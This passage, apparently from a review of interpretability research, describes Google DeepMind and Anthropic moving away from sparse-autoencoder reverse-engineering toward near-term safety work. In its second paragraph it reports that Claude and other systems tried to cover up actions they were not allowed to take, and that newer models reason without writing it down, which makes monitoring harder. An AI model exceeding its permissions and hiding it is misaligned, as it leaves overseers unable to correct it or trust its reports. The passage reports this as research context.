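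The larger change is in priorities. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team, which had already scaled back its SAE research, announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it was moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. Lindsey (2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December. The Anthropic team had mainly pursued a long-term plan to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now puts more effort into work that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

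The main reasons Lindsey gives for this are new needs rather than problems with SAEs. Claude and other systems have misbehaved in ways that call for investigation, including attempts to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Newer models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor by reading their output. DeepMind's decision to cut back is better evidence about SAEs, because its team cited its own negative results.

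The change gives Anthropic's researchers less reason to return to a model from 2024, but only they can make the measurements needed to answer some open questions about the original results, such as why the Golden Gate Bridge feature tolerated such strong steering.
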